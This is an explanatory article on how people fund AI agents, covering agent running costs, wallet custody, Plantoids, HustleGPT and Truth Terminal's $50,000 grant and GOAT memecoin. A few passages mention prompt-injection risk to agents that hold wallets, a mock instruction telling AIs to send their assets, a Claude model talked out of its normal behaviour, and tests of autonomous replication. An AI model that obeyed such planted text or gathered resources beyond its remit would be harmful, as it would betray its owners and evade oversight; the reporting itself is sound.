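# Voluntary human funding of AI agents, from the first gifts to December 2026

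## What an AI agent has to pay for, and the problem of its first income

Voluntary human funding of AI agents is money that people give to AI systems as grants, tips, tokens or donations, along with the small sums they pay them out of curiosity or sympathy. The practice is older than today's chatbots, as artists were already building works supported by tips in the 2010s. By the autumn of 2026, thousands of agents were emailing strangers to ask for money.

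An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads text and writes a continuation) run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Ordinary software sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of the available tools and the history so far. The model's reply may include a command, such as to search the web or send an email. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the history and sends the whole text back for the next step. This repeats until the agent finishes, somebody stops it or the money runs out.

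### Running costs

An agent's running cost is what it spends per day on model use, servers and services, and model use is usually most of it. Companies that host models charge by the token. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek's price page, *Models & Pricing*, defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek multiplies the number of tokens by the price and deducts the charge from a balance that the customer has topped up or the company has granted, so the balance has to be funded before the agent can start.

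The loop makes agents more expensive to run than chatbots. According to the documentation for Claude Code, the programming agent from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, and each time the model uses tools, it sends another request with the results. On its 200th step, an agent may be paying for the model to reread the previous 199. Providers reduce this cost by storing text that the model has already processed, which is called caching, and charging much less for rereading it. Even so, DeepSeek (2026) wrote in the release note for its V4.1 Flash model that these rereading charges often make up a large share of what agents cost.

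Three of a model's prices matter here: those for new input, cached input and output. V4.1 Flash is a cheap model. Franzen (2026) reported its September 2026 launch prices, which double during seven peak hours on weekdays, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The expensive example is Anthropic's most capable generally available model, whose prices are given in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table applies both price lists to a hypothetical but plausible agent that takes 200 steps a day. At each step, the agent rereads 50,000 tokens of history, takes in 2,000 new ones and writes 500. The table leaves out any charge for putting text into the cache.

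| Charge | Tokens per day | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 10 million | $0.03 (at $0.003 per million) | $2.00 (at $0.20 per million) |
| New input | 400,000 | $0.06 (at $0.15 per million) | $3.20 (at $8 per million) |
| Output | 100,000 | $0.06 (at $0.60 per million) | $4.00 (at $40 per million) |
| Total per day | | $0.15 | $9.20 |

The same activity costs about sixty times as much on the expensive model. The totals also assume that the cache always works, which is optimistic for an agent that spends its time waiting for people to answer emails. According to Anthropic, the cache in Claude Code lasts five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token, and the first message after a longer break means reprocessing everything at the full rate. For the agent in the table, on Fable 5.2, a reread would then cost 40 cents instead of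 one cent. Waking once an hour just to check its inbox would cost $9.60 a day.

Actual averages fall in the same range. iLands is a platform whose agents have to pay for their own activity in credits (the company calls them "tokens", but they are not units of text). Its founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement reproduced by Smith (2026) that about 1,000 credits equal $1 of computing and that the average agent spends about 230 credits, or 23 cents, a day. Tang added that the company was covering a lot of the cost, so the true figure may be higher. At the high end, Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large organisations at around $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users. These figures cover several models, and one developer may run several agents at once, so they give only a rough idea of what a heavily used agent costs. Costs also have no natural ceiling,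 since Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to run for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, each of which uses its own tokens.

The server costs almost nothing by comparison. Hostman's *Agent Billing* page lists the hosting company's price as $0.10 a month per agent, plus model use. An agent could also avoid paying a model company by renting chips and running a model with public weights, such as V4.1 Flash. But that model has 552 billion parameters and needs several data-centre chips working together, and renting them makes little sense for a single agent that would otherwise spend 15 cents a day. Smaller expenses include a domain name, a phone number for registering an account, and the fee that a payment company or cryptocurrency network takes from each transfer. Some of these are cheap but hard for an agent to get, because the company providing them asks for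 a person's identity document.

### The bootstrapping problem

An agent faces a bootstrapping problem: it needs money to run and to earn, but has none until it earns some or someone gives it some. Unlike a penniless freelancer, an agent with an empty balance cannot even write an application for work, because writing one costs money. Its first income, meaning the first money it gets from outside before it has any record of earning, is also the hardest to get, because the agent has no reviews or past customers. Somebody therefore has to provide seed capital, which is money given or lent to the agent before it earns, to pay its first costs. In practice the developer or the platform nearly always provides it, and it is unclear whether strangers would.

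*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an email from Yun, an iLands agent that had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Its service listing had "zero orders in 26 days", and every action, including the search for work, used up some of its budget. By Tang's figures, a new iLands agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits. At the average rate of spending, an agent uses about 6,000 credits in 26 days, so one that started with 3,000 would have stopped halfway through that period.

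Autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining resources and running further copies of itself without human help. People who assess this ability care about how an agent gets its first income because a copy that cannot pay for its computer stops running. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists obtaining computing power among the abilities that the institute's RepliBench tests track. It reports that several of these abilities are improving, though only in "controlled, simplified environments". Tests in this field often give the agent money or simulate the payment, so a good score does not show whether the agent could have obtained its first dollars by itself.

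A little arithmetic shows what seed capital can and can't do. Call the seed S, the daily running cost c and the daily income r. The runway, which is how long the agent can run on its balance at its present cost and income, is then

runway = S / (c − r) days, if r is less than c,

and unlimited if r is equal to c or greater. An agent with $10 that spends $0.50 a day and earns nothing lasts 20 days. An income of $0.25 a day doubles that to 40. At $0.45 a day it lasts 200 days, and at $0.50 it no longer needs the seed at all.

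Doubling the gift only doubles the runway, while a small rise in income can multiply the runway when the agent is already close to covering its costs. Each also increases the effect of the other. One more donated dollar buys two days for the agent that earns nothing and twenty days for the one that earns $0.45 a day.

The formula assumes that cost and income are steady, but income is not steady at the start. Suppose an agent costs $0.50 a day to run and will earn $1 a day, but only from the thirtieth day on. Under the formula it is viable, but if it starts with $10 it runs out of money on day 20. It needed $15 to reach its first customer. A donor could cover the shortfall, and the amount required depends heavily on the model. In the table, $10 runs the cheap agent for about 67 days and the expensive one for just over a day.

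A poor agent should not necessarily choose the cheap model, because a better one may earn more. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, Anthropic lists a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Spending more per day makes the agent's money run out sooner, but it may improve the odds that income arrives before then.

### Wallets, keys and custody

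All of this depends on the agent being able to spend what people give it, and often it cannot. A bank account needs a legally recognised holder, so money in a bank "for" an agent is in the name of a person or company. This is one reason so many of the episodes involve cryptocurrency.

A cryptocurrency is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. It records how much money sits at each address. An address works much like an account number, and anyone who knows it can send money to it. Spending that money requires a signature made with the address's secret key, which is in effect a very long random number. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who or what made it. A wallet is software that holds the secret key, so an agent with access to a wallet can pay for things without a bank or a passport.

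Anyone with a copy of the key can also spend the money, and no one can reverse a payment. Custody, meaning actual control over the money, therefore matters more than whose name is on the wallet. Typically the key is stored on a server that the agent's developer rents. The developer can copy the key, rewrite the agent's instructions or turn the server off, and so has custody even if the agent signs every payment. Some developers keep the key to themselves and make payments when the agent requests them. On a platform such as iLands, the agent has only a balance recorded in the company's database. A few projects instead lock the key in a sealed part of a processor that even the server's owner can't read, although the owner can still turn the server off.

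It has become easy to give an agent control of cryptocurrency. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". The crypto critic White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, responded with a mock instruction telling any AI that read it to transfer all its assets to White. The joke points to a real risk, because agents act on text, and a stranger who can get text in front of one can try to persuade it to hand over its money.

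### Five kinds of payment

News stories about people "funding" an AI agent mix together payments that have rather little in common.

An unconditional gift is seed capital for which the donor gets nothing in return. The agent can spend it if the money arrives in a wallet or balance that the agent controls. The best-known example is the $50,000 that the investor Marc Andreessen gave in 2024 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. Agents now ask for such gifts. Tom's Guide's *ai agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes an email asking Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to help fund an agent's continued existence.

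A tip is a small payment, of an amount the payer chooses, for something they have already enjoyed, such as a picture or a post. It also gives the agent money to spend, subject to the same condition about custody. Unlike a one-off grant, tips can recur, and an agent that keeps receiving them has something close to an income.

Buying a token tied to an agent usually doesn't fund the agent. The token is usually a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token with no product or revenue behind it that people trade because of a joke or the attention it gets. The buyer's money goes to whoever is selling, and the buyer generally hopes to resell the token for more. The agent gets money only if it sells tokens it holds or receives a share of the trading fees. Tokens it hasn't sold have a paper value, the number of tokens times the last price, which the agent can't use to pay a server company and which can far exceed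 what a sale would bring.

Payment for work is harder to classify when the buyer doesn't much need the work. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages in three days from iLands agents offering to do research for around $25 to fund their own activity. Tangermann received similar pitches, including one to "name any street on Earth", and pointed out that a newsroom that wanted AI-written articles could generate them for free. Someone who pays anyway does so largely from sympathy or curiosity, so most of the price is a gift. If the full $25 reached an average iLands agent, it would cover more than three months of its costs. But such a sale could be mistaken for income, r in the formula, when it may be a one-time addition to S.

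In a pass-through donation, the agent solicits the gift, but the money goes straight to a charity and never reaches the agent. In the first season of the AI Village, a project that gives several agents a computer each and a common goal, the agents raised about $2,000 this way, according to *My pitch for the AI Village*. The essay mainly explains its author's decision to donate $100,000 to the project itself. That donation, about fifty times what the agents had raised for charity, paid to keep the agents running but went to the people in charge of them.

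Because the labels are so loose, it helps to ask four questions about every episode. The first is who paid, since a developer topping up an agent's balance is not evidence that strangers are generous. The second is who held the money, and whether the agent could have spent it without a human's consent. The third is what a human did for the agent, such as opening its accounts, passing the identity checks or publicising its appeal, because a gift that depended on that help would not have reached an agent acting alone. The fourth is whether the agent went on to earn from people who wanted what it sold, or spent the gift and needed another.

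## 2015 to 2023: artworks that lived on tips, and a chatbot given $100

### Plantoids

In 2014 Primavera De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar at the French research agency CNRS, began designing the Plantoid, a sculpture that would collect the money for its own reproduction. Her art collective, Okhaos, presented the first one in 2015. A Plantoid is a mechanical flower of welded metal with a cryptocurrency address. Part of it is a smart contract, a program that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. The program is stored on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency. De Filippi was studying the legal problems of such programs, and she told Meier in *When the Artwork Hires the Artist* that people took them for science fiction until they had an object to look at.

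Visitors tip a Plantoid by scanning a code and sending bitcoin, and the sculpture responds with colours and sounds, according to *Crypto art* (2019). When the tips reach a threshold, the contract opens a call for proposals, and artists submit designs for the next Plantoid. *Plantoid* (Myers, 2015) quotes a project page that suggested a threshold of $1,000 for the first sculpture.

Donors choose the winning proposal by a vote, whose rules De Filippi described to Verbist (2017) in *Primavera De Filippi*. Each proposal has its own bitcoin address, and donors send a tiny payment to the one they prefer. Their votes count in proportion to what they have given. The contract pays its whole balance to the winning artists, who build the new sculpture. That sculpture then collects its own tips and sends part of its income to its ancestors, an arrangement that Bitcoin Magazine's *Plantoids* compared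 to a pyramid scheme.

None of this requires an intelligent machine, because the contract only compares a balance with a number, counts votes and makes a payment. De Filippi told Verbist that a Plantoid can't judge the artistic merit of a proposal, so people have to. Later Plantoids use generative AI, but only to make things for the people who pay, such as the animated poems of Plantoid16.

Donations can therefore fund reproduction without anything resembling an AI agent, as long as people are willing to build the copies. A Plantoid's contract covers only the payment. De Filippi also expected the sculptures to evolve, since the designs that attracted the most money would have the most descendants. Such a process favours designs that appeal to donors, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

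It can also be very slow. At $10 a week, a Plantoid would need almost two years to collect $1,000. *Gaka-chu* (2022), a paper about a painting robot that auctions its pictures, warned that a donation-based model could lead to long waits and deadlocks, and did not count such artworks as economically autonomous. A Plantoid can wait, because De Filippi designed it so that it cannot die. If it receives nothing, it doesn't reproduce. Its running cost in the runway formula is zero, but only because De Filippi does the upkeep. She told Meier that she is constantly repairing the infrastructure because the services around a blockchain keep becoming obsolete.

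By November 2015 the first Plantoid had received 0.0105 bitcoin in online tips, then worth $3.38, according to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce*. That was about a third of one percent of the suggested threshold. This was hardly a fair test, because the sculpture was tucked away in Paris while Okhaos looked for a better place to show it.

Anyone who donates to one of the later Plantoids receives a "seed", an NFT (a unique blockchain record that people can trade). Seed holders vote on the proposals, and the Plantoid gets a royalty whenever somebody resells a seed. In 2024, Sotheby's estimated the value of one seed at $7,000 to $10,000 (*'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*). Although this is an estimate and not a sale price, it shows how far the project had moved from tips. People who buy seeds may be patrons, speculators or both.

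It is unclear how much Plantoids have collected in total. Gazelli Art House's *Primavera De Filippi* dates Plantoid16 to 2023, so the numbering had reached 16 by then. De Filippi told Meier that she often still makes the new Plantoids herself, so tips may have contributed little to some of them.

Who controlled a Plantoid's money depended on the version. Myers pointed out in 2015 that Ethereum, the blockchain that ran the contract, could not yet manage bitcoin balances. Since the first Plantoid collected bitcoin, somebody outside the contract, presumably Okhaos, must have held the key. A contract that collects Ethereum's own currency can hold it without a key that someone could copy. If its author has left no back door, the program has stronger custody of its money than most AI agents do today.

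Bitcoin Magazine wrote that nobody could buy a Plantoid because it owned itself, though it conceded that the law didn't recognise such self-ownership. But Kate Vass Galerie's *PRIMAVERA DE FILIPPI* page lists Plantoid #5, which the gallery showed in Zürich in 2019, as sold out. De Filippi told Meier that it is also unclear who could sue an artist who took the commission and built nothing.

The seeds are the closest thing a Plantoid has to a product. People may want them as art or as an investment, so buying one isn't purely charity. But humans wrote the contract, welded the metal, judged the proposals and kept the system running.

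### HustleGPT

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, could write a business plan, which a Plantoid's contract could not do. The next day Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer in Oklahoma City, told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 to turn into as much money as possible without breaking the law. Fall would carry out its instructions and report the cash total. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) reproduced the prompt, which ended with "No manual labor." Fall explained on The Startup Ideas Podcast that the prompt included this rule because GPT-4 had first proposed spending $50 on a lawnmower and printing some flyers.

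GPT-4 had no tools and could only return text, so it was not an AI agent, and Fall had to act for it. It proposed an affiliate site, which earns a commission when readers buy the products it links to, and named it Green Gadget Guru. Fall registered the domain, paid for hosting and built the pages. He put GPT-4's description of a logo into an image generator and redrew the result.

Fall also posted all of this on Twitter, where the first post reached about 20 million views in five days. Followers began offering money in return for a share of the business, and Fall passed their offers to GPT-4 to accept, refuse or negotiate. The project's early accounts, taken from the running totals that Fall (2023) posted, were as follows.

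| Entry | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fall's own money | +$100.00 | $100.00 |
| First investor | +$100.00 | $200.00 |
| Domain name | −$8.16 | $191.84 |
| Hosting | −$28.00 | $163.84 |
| Other receipts, less any spending | +$715.00 | $878.84 |
| New investor, for 2% of the company | +$500.00 | $1,378.84 |

At least $1,315 of this came from other people. Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), an article based on an interview with Fall, reports that the project raised $1,378.84 in one day, but that was the balance, which included Fall's own $100. The accounts leave out the cost of the model, which ChatGPT offered only to paying subscribers, so Fall was paying for it separately.

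Fall was offered more money than he accepted. He wrote that his messages were flooded and that he would take no more investors unless the terms were "highly favorable". The total pledged is unclear, and accounts of what he received conflict. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that Fall claimed about $7,800 in investments after four days, while Harrison Dupré's *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?* puts the claim at roughly $7,700 in donations. Mercury, however, reports that Fall never took funding again after the $1,378.84.

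Entry fees may explain some of the gap. Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* records that Fall opened a Discord chat group on 17 March and charged $5 to join. Two days later it had 1,501 members, which would have brought in about $7,500 if they had all paid. That is a guess, and it fits badly with Fall's statement the same day that revenue was $130. Only the smaller sum is supported by anything like accounts.

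The $130 was mostly for advertising in Fall's tweets. Greg Isenberg, the podcast's host, paid $65 to promote an online community for people interested in AI. GPT-4 approved the advertisement, which Isenberg said brought in thousands of members. He was buying access to Fall's audience, though Fall said he would probably have posted the link anyway.

A month after the launch, Mercury reported that Green Gadget Guru had one active partnership and no revenue from sales. The site had one finished article, and the rest was mostly placeholder text. Harrison Dupré found that every product category showed the same green shirt, with no products to click through to.

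On 12 April Fall announced that he would put other work ahead of the project. Some followers accused him of grifting. A few months later the site showed only an error page. Fall had not answered Harrison Dupré's latest questions, and she could not establish whether the roughly $7,700 had ever gone into the business. She thought the project had failed because Fall lost interest or was overwhelmed, not because he was malicious.

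The investments turned out to be worth very little. The first investor, a follower known as MashedPotato, had paid $100 for 4% of revenue, which came to $5.20 of the $130 earned. The $500 for 2% would have earned $2.60. A web designer also agreed to work for 1.5%, or $1.95, but the share would start to vest only after a year, and the project stalled within a month. With returns this small, most of what these people gave was in effect a gift.

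Fall had custody of the money. Two days into the experiment, he said on the podcast that the model could not hold a bank account or any currency and that everything still had to go through him. GPT-4 chose what to buy and which investors to accept, but its decisions took effect only because Fall had promised to follow them. When he turned to other work, GPT-4 had no way to keep using the money people had sent.

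### What the money was for

The payments followed the publicity. Fall had fewer than 4,000 followers before the first post and more than 96,000 within days, and most of the money arrived before the site had anything to sell. On the first full day, a critic quoted by Know Your Meme objected that the Twitter thread seemed to be the main source of income but was not GPT-4's idea. The objection is a good one, because strangers would probably not have sent $1,315 to a person who had invented the same dull affiliate site and posted about it.

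Other people tried the same prompt without Fall's fame. In *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, a developer writing as AI Co-Founded describes keeping a public list of these attempts, which grew to almost 90. The developer's own venture, a set of scripts for learning programming with a chatbot, had low traffic and no sales at the time the developer wrote. This is weak evidence, because the developer describes only one attempt in any detail, but it suggests that Fall's money did not come from the model's business advice.

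The gifts also prevented the part of the experiment most relevant to first income. Fall had wanted to see what GPT-4 would do with its last $10, and was ready to go round garage sales on its instructions. Then people sent money "to give it runway", as he put it, and the balance never fell that low. The experiment therefore left open whether the model could have earned any money.

Some of Fall's work was clerical, such as pasting GPT-4's code into a website and publishing it, which he named as the ability he most wished the model had. In later agents, software took over this work. The rest needed a person, however good the model's text was. Fall had the accounts that could receive investors' money, and he went on CNN, where GPT-4's instruction was to use the airtime to recruit staff. The Plantoids also needed people, both for the welding and for a legal status that a sculpture doesn't have.

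## July 2024: an investor gives Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X (formerly Twitter). The gift was nearly forty times the total that HustleGPT's accounts show from outsiders, about $1,315. Once again a person had to receive the money, this time the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey. Commentators disagree about whether Andreessen was funding the bot or Ayrey.

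### What the bot did and what Ayrey did

Ayrey is an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. Before Truth Terminal, he set up the Claude Backrooms, where copies of Anthropic's Claude talk to one another at length without a human taking part. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes a small community of researchers who run such "infinite backrooms", in which models drop their usual restraint and joke, argue and invent religions. Truth Terminal posted constantly about one of these religions, the Goatse Gospel, which is named after an obscene picture that people on the early web tricked each other into opening.

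Ayrey built the bot from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose weights Meta had made public. He fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller collection of text so that it would write more like that text. The collection included his own conversations with a Claude model that he had talked out of its normal behaviour. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the collection was perhaps 500 megabytes.

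The model's voice was therefore partly Ayrey's. He told Agnew that the model at first talked the way he does, and that it then wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. Lines like these are weak evidence that the model wanted anything, because a fine-tuned model imitates its training text, but they gave readers a character to like or feel sorry for.

The model could only produce text. At the time of the grant, Know Your Meme reported that Ayrey prompted it and then posted what it wrote. It is less clear how much he shaped the posts, because his own descriptions differ. Just after the grant, he said the tweets were the bot's own and he only checked them for "isms and infohazards", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. (An infohazard is information that could harm people who learn it.) Lazar, writing in October, reported that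 Ayrey removed racism but left in the sexual content, and also chose which posts the bot answered. The bot received only a limited stream of what other people wrote, including some of its private messages.

Ayrey described something closer to editing in the interview with Agnew. A language model usually gives a different continuation each time it runs on the same text. Ayrey said that he selects among these branches, picks out the parts that matter and generates more from there. Suppose he chose among four continuations at each of five points. The finished text would be one of 1,024 possibilities, and Ayrey would have chosen it. Selecting branches can steer the text almost anywhere the model is able to go, whereas removing the occasional offensive post leaves most of the writing to the model.

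His practice may have changed between these accounts, but the public could not check it either way. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* objected that outsiders can't verify which actions of Truth Terminal and similar bots came from the AI, since the creator also has the password to the X account and the key to the wallet.

There is some reason to be sceptical of Ayrey's claims about what the bot did. A few months after the grant, he credited it with creating a website for a memecoin and helping to register the domain. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reported that it had done neither.

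In July 2024, Truth Terminal was barely an AI agent. It had no tools of its own, and Ayrey carried out every step, much as Fall had done for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had written a business plan for Fall to follow, whereas Truth Terminal mostly wrote posts for Ayrey to publish.

### The exchange with Andreessen

Truth Terminal began posting in mid-June and at first had only a few dozen followers. Then Andreessen followed the account, "seemingly out of nowhere", according to The Information, and started to chat and joke with it and flatter it.

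The discussion of money seems to have begun privately, probably in messages. International Business Times begins its account with a post in which Truth Terminal wrote that it was talking with Andreessen "about buying me and releasing me". It refused to be bought and asked instead for a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions.

Andreessen replied that he thought the bot had wanted to buy him. The bot agreed that this had been the original idea, but said it now preferred an arrangement that would oblige Andreessen to release the bot, or something equally good, as open source.

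Andreessen then suggested a grant instead of an investment, and asked what the bot needed to reach its goals. It gave him a list:

- "a CPU to call my own", with no price attached
- $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", presumably more fine-tuning
- $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case it lost the ability to make money

The bot added that it planned to launch a crypto token and sell it only to people who had engaged with it enough, so that only those with a real interest in the project could sabotage it. Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a bitcoin address and sent the money. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the transfer to 9 July, and Know Your Meme, publishing the next afternoon, dated it to the evening of 9 July.

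Ayrey ran the model and controlled its account, so anyone buying Truth Terminal would have had to buy it from him, and only he could release it. Andreessen therefore could not have kept the promise the bot was asking him for. Switching to a grant avoided this problem. A grant transferred no ownership, so Andreessen and the bot could agree to it in a public thread without a contract.

The two priced items come to between $30,000 and $45,000, which left $5,000 to $20,000 of the grant for the CPU. Asking for a CPU was technically naive, since a model of that size runs very slowly on an ordinary processor and people normally use graphics chips. The largest item was the reserve, at 40% to 60% of what Andreessen sent, which was in effect money to keep the bot running.

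The $50,000 more or less removed running costs as a worry for a project this small. How long it could last depended on how Ayrey ran the model. If a suitable rented server cost $5 an hour, the money would have paid for 10,000 hours, or almost fourteen months of continuous use. It could have lasted many times longer if the model ran only when Ayrey was generating posts.

The token plan matters because a16z later told the story in a different order. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, a summary of their podcast episode about the bot, wrote that the funding "sparked" its ambition to launch a token. By International Business Times' account, the bot announced the plan during the negotiation, before the money moved. Andreessen therefore knew about it when he paid. (GOAT, the token that made the bot famous that October, was someone else's creation.)

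The plan is not strong evidence of a strategy, though. Know Your Meme quotes the bot demanding protection from "tokenisation" and "commodification", and saying that its goal was to write poetry and not to make money. These statements don't form a consistent position, and generating posts one at a time from a mixture of jokes and philosophy did not require one.

### The wallet and the spending

A language model can't create a bitcoin wallet just by writing an address. Wallet software computes the address from a secret key and includes a checksum, a few extra characters that let other software catch typing mistakes. A random string that looked like an address would pass that check less than once in a billion tries, and even then nobody would have the key needed to spend any bitcoin sent to it.

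The wallet must have existed by the time the bot posted the address, and Ayrey had almost certainly made it. It is unclear whether he made it before the bot began talking about money or only when Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin. After the transfer, Conor Grogan, a director at Coinbase, offered to help Truth Terminal generate a wallet securely. The offer suggests that Grogan had doubts about the first wallet's security or didn't know how Ayrey had made it.

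Ayrey had custody of the bitcoin. Lazar wrote in October 2024 that the bot could act only through Ayrey, whom he called "the agent's agent". IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. The quote appears next to the bot's later token holdings, which were on a different blockchain, so Ayrey may not have meant the bitcoin, but there is no sign that he treated it differently. Lazar also reported that Ayrey planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet, which suggests that it did not already have control.

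Human control makes the grant poor evidence of an independent agent, but it also kept the money safe. Many people tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them its funds. Lazar called these attempts pointless because the bot could not send anything and Ayrey presumably wouldn't fall for them. A bot with its own key would have had to resist every attempt itself.

Much less is known about what the grant bought. The bot told its followers that it would pay for computing, upgrade its abilities, set up a Discord chat server and "pay some humans to help me out". Several accounts replied asking for work. When Know Your Meme asked about the money, the bot answered that it would make Ayrey sing silly songs and then campaign to elect him prime minister of New Zealand. It estimated its chance of success at better than even.

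Andreessen reportedly said that the bot had paid about $1,000 for image generation, which would be 2% of the grant. The report is unconfirmed, and his account would be second-hand anyway because Ayrey controlled the payments. Ayrey does not appear to have posted running totals as Fall did. Bitcoin's public ledger records when money leaves an address but not what it pays for. Protos wrote in October that people had spent three months watching the wallet to see whether the AI would find a way to make more money.

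### Whom the grant was for

The gift can be read as the story of an AI that persuaded a stranger to fund it. In public, Andreessen negotiated with the bot rather than Ayrey, and the amount he sent fits the budget in the bot's posts. Ayrey vouched that those posts were the bot's own. a16z's summary of the podcast describes Truth Terminal as an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently, and presents the bot as the recipient.

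Ayrey's own experience also gives this view some support. He told Agnew that the model's humour and "stickiness" had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. He could therefore use tools for it that it lacked. Ayrey was in a sense its first donor, since he had been giving it his time, and presumably paying for its computing, before Andreessen became involved.

Andreessen took each of the steps that led to the payment. He found the bot, began the flattery, proposed the grant, asked what the bot needed and asked for the address. The bot contributed a refusal, a wish list and some good jokes. The exchange looks more like a donor making a gift than a target giving in to persuasion.

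Protos argued that the real recipient was Ayrey, that Andreessen knew this, and that both men were playing up the bot's autonomy for an audience. Ayrey could modify the bot's code or shut it down whenever he liked. The Information, more cautiously, called the gift an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project. Andreessen said on the podcast that he had found the whole thing hilarious. He also had reason to enjoy the attention, since his firm invests in both AI and cryptocurrency, and a bot that receives bitcoin is a good advertisement for the two together.

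Protos gave no direct evidence of what Andreessen was thinking, but its conclusion is very likely right. Ayrey publicly confirmed that the grant had arrived and explained that he filtered the posts. An experienced technology investor would also know that a language model with an X account has someone running it.

a16z later funded Ayrey openly. In June 2025 Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, announced eight recipients of the firm's grants for open-source AI. One was "Andy Ayrey (@truth_terminal)", for exploring AI autonomy and cultural influence through "semi-autonomous agents". The programme gives grants and not investments, which is the same distinction that Andreessen had drawn in his conversation with the bot. The firm had also gone from calling the bot autonomous to calling such agents semi-autonomous.

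This is decent evidence that a16z saw Ayrey as the person doing the work. But the grant was made nearly a year later, when the bot was already famous, so it doesn't establish what Andreessen intended in July 2024. The announcement also doesn't clearly separate Ayrey from the bot, because its introduction lists "truth_terminal", the name of the bot's account, among the researchers whose work it praises.

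The 2025 grant is perhaps more useful as a comparison, because it shows what arts funding normally looks like, with a named recipient, a stated purpose and a selection programme. If Andreessen had only wanted to support Ayrey in 2024, he could have written to him. Instead, he haggled in public with Truth Terminal, a fictional-sounding character, and paid into an address it had posted.

Andreessen was probably paying for the entertainment as well as supporting the bot. The money went to Ayrey, and Andreessen had to rely on his goodwill to spend it on the bot. But Andreessen would probably not have sent $50,000 to an unknown web designer who had posted the same jokes under his own name. In that sense, the model's text raised the money, though Ayrey edited it and Andreessen was already a fan.

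The grant is a poor guide to what an agent could raise by asking. Andreessen, who is very rich, picked out an account with a few dozen followers, largely because it appealed to his sense of humour. Other bots could copy its list of needs and its pleas for respect, but they couldn't make him notice them.

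## October 2024 to 2025: memecoins multiply the gift on paper

An anonymous person created the cryptocurrency GOAT, Truth Terminal endorsed it, and strangers sent some of it to a wallet in the bot's name. Social media posts in October 2024 said that Andreessen had given an AI $50,000 and, wrongly, that the AI had then launched a cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The blog amistrongeryet quoted one version, in which Truth Terminal was "on its way to being the first AI agent millionaire". Protos called the popular version fake news and noted that Ayrey himself had said neither he nor the bot made the coin.

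Andreessen's money had made the bot better known, but it contributed at most indirectly to the bot's second fortune. It was in bitcoin, on a different blockchain from GOAT, and there is no sign that anyone spent it on the new token. The second fortune came from other people, whose motives were more mixed than Andreessen's, and was much harder to spend.

### How the bot came to endorse GOAT

Truth Terminal had been posting about "Goatseus Maximus", supposedly a new species of goatse, and had vowed to keep writing about it until it existed. On 10 October, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, somebody used the name for a memecoin, GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), an academic paper about chatbots like Truth Terminal and their followers, also attributes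 GOAT to an anonymous pump.fun user. Lazar noted that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar, which gave some grounds for suspecting that he had created the token. Andreessen denied any connection to it, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by Arkham, a company that tracks cryptocurrency wallets.

Before Truth Terminal got its own coin, traders had launched one in honour of another AI account, Fi, but it didn't take off. Fi then had an exchange with Truth Terminal, and an X user invited Truth Terminal to post a Solana address to receive some GOAT. Truth Terminal replied with one. As with the bitcoin in July, a person must have made the wallet first.

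People who had bought GOAT then tried to get the bot to talk about it. Squiffs reported in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that they coaxed it until it wrote "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." When some users raised concerns, Ayrey answered that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", apparently meaning that every continuation he generated promoted a coin. This is unsurprising when most of the messages a model receives are about coins. Ayrey could still have declined to post the result, but choosing a different branch would not have helped much.

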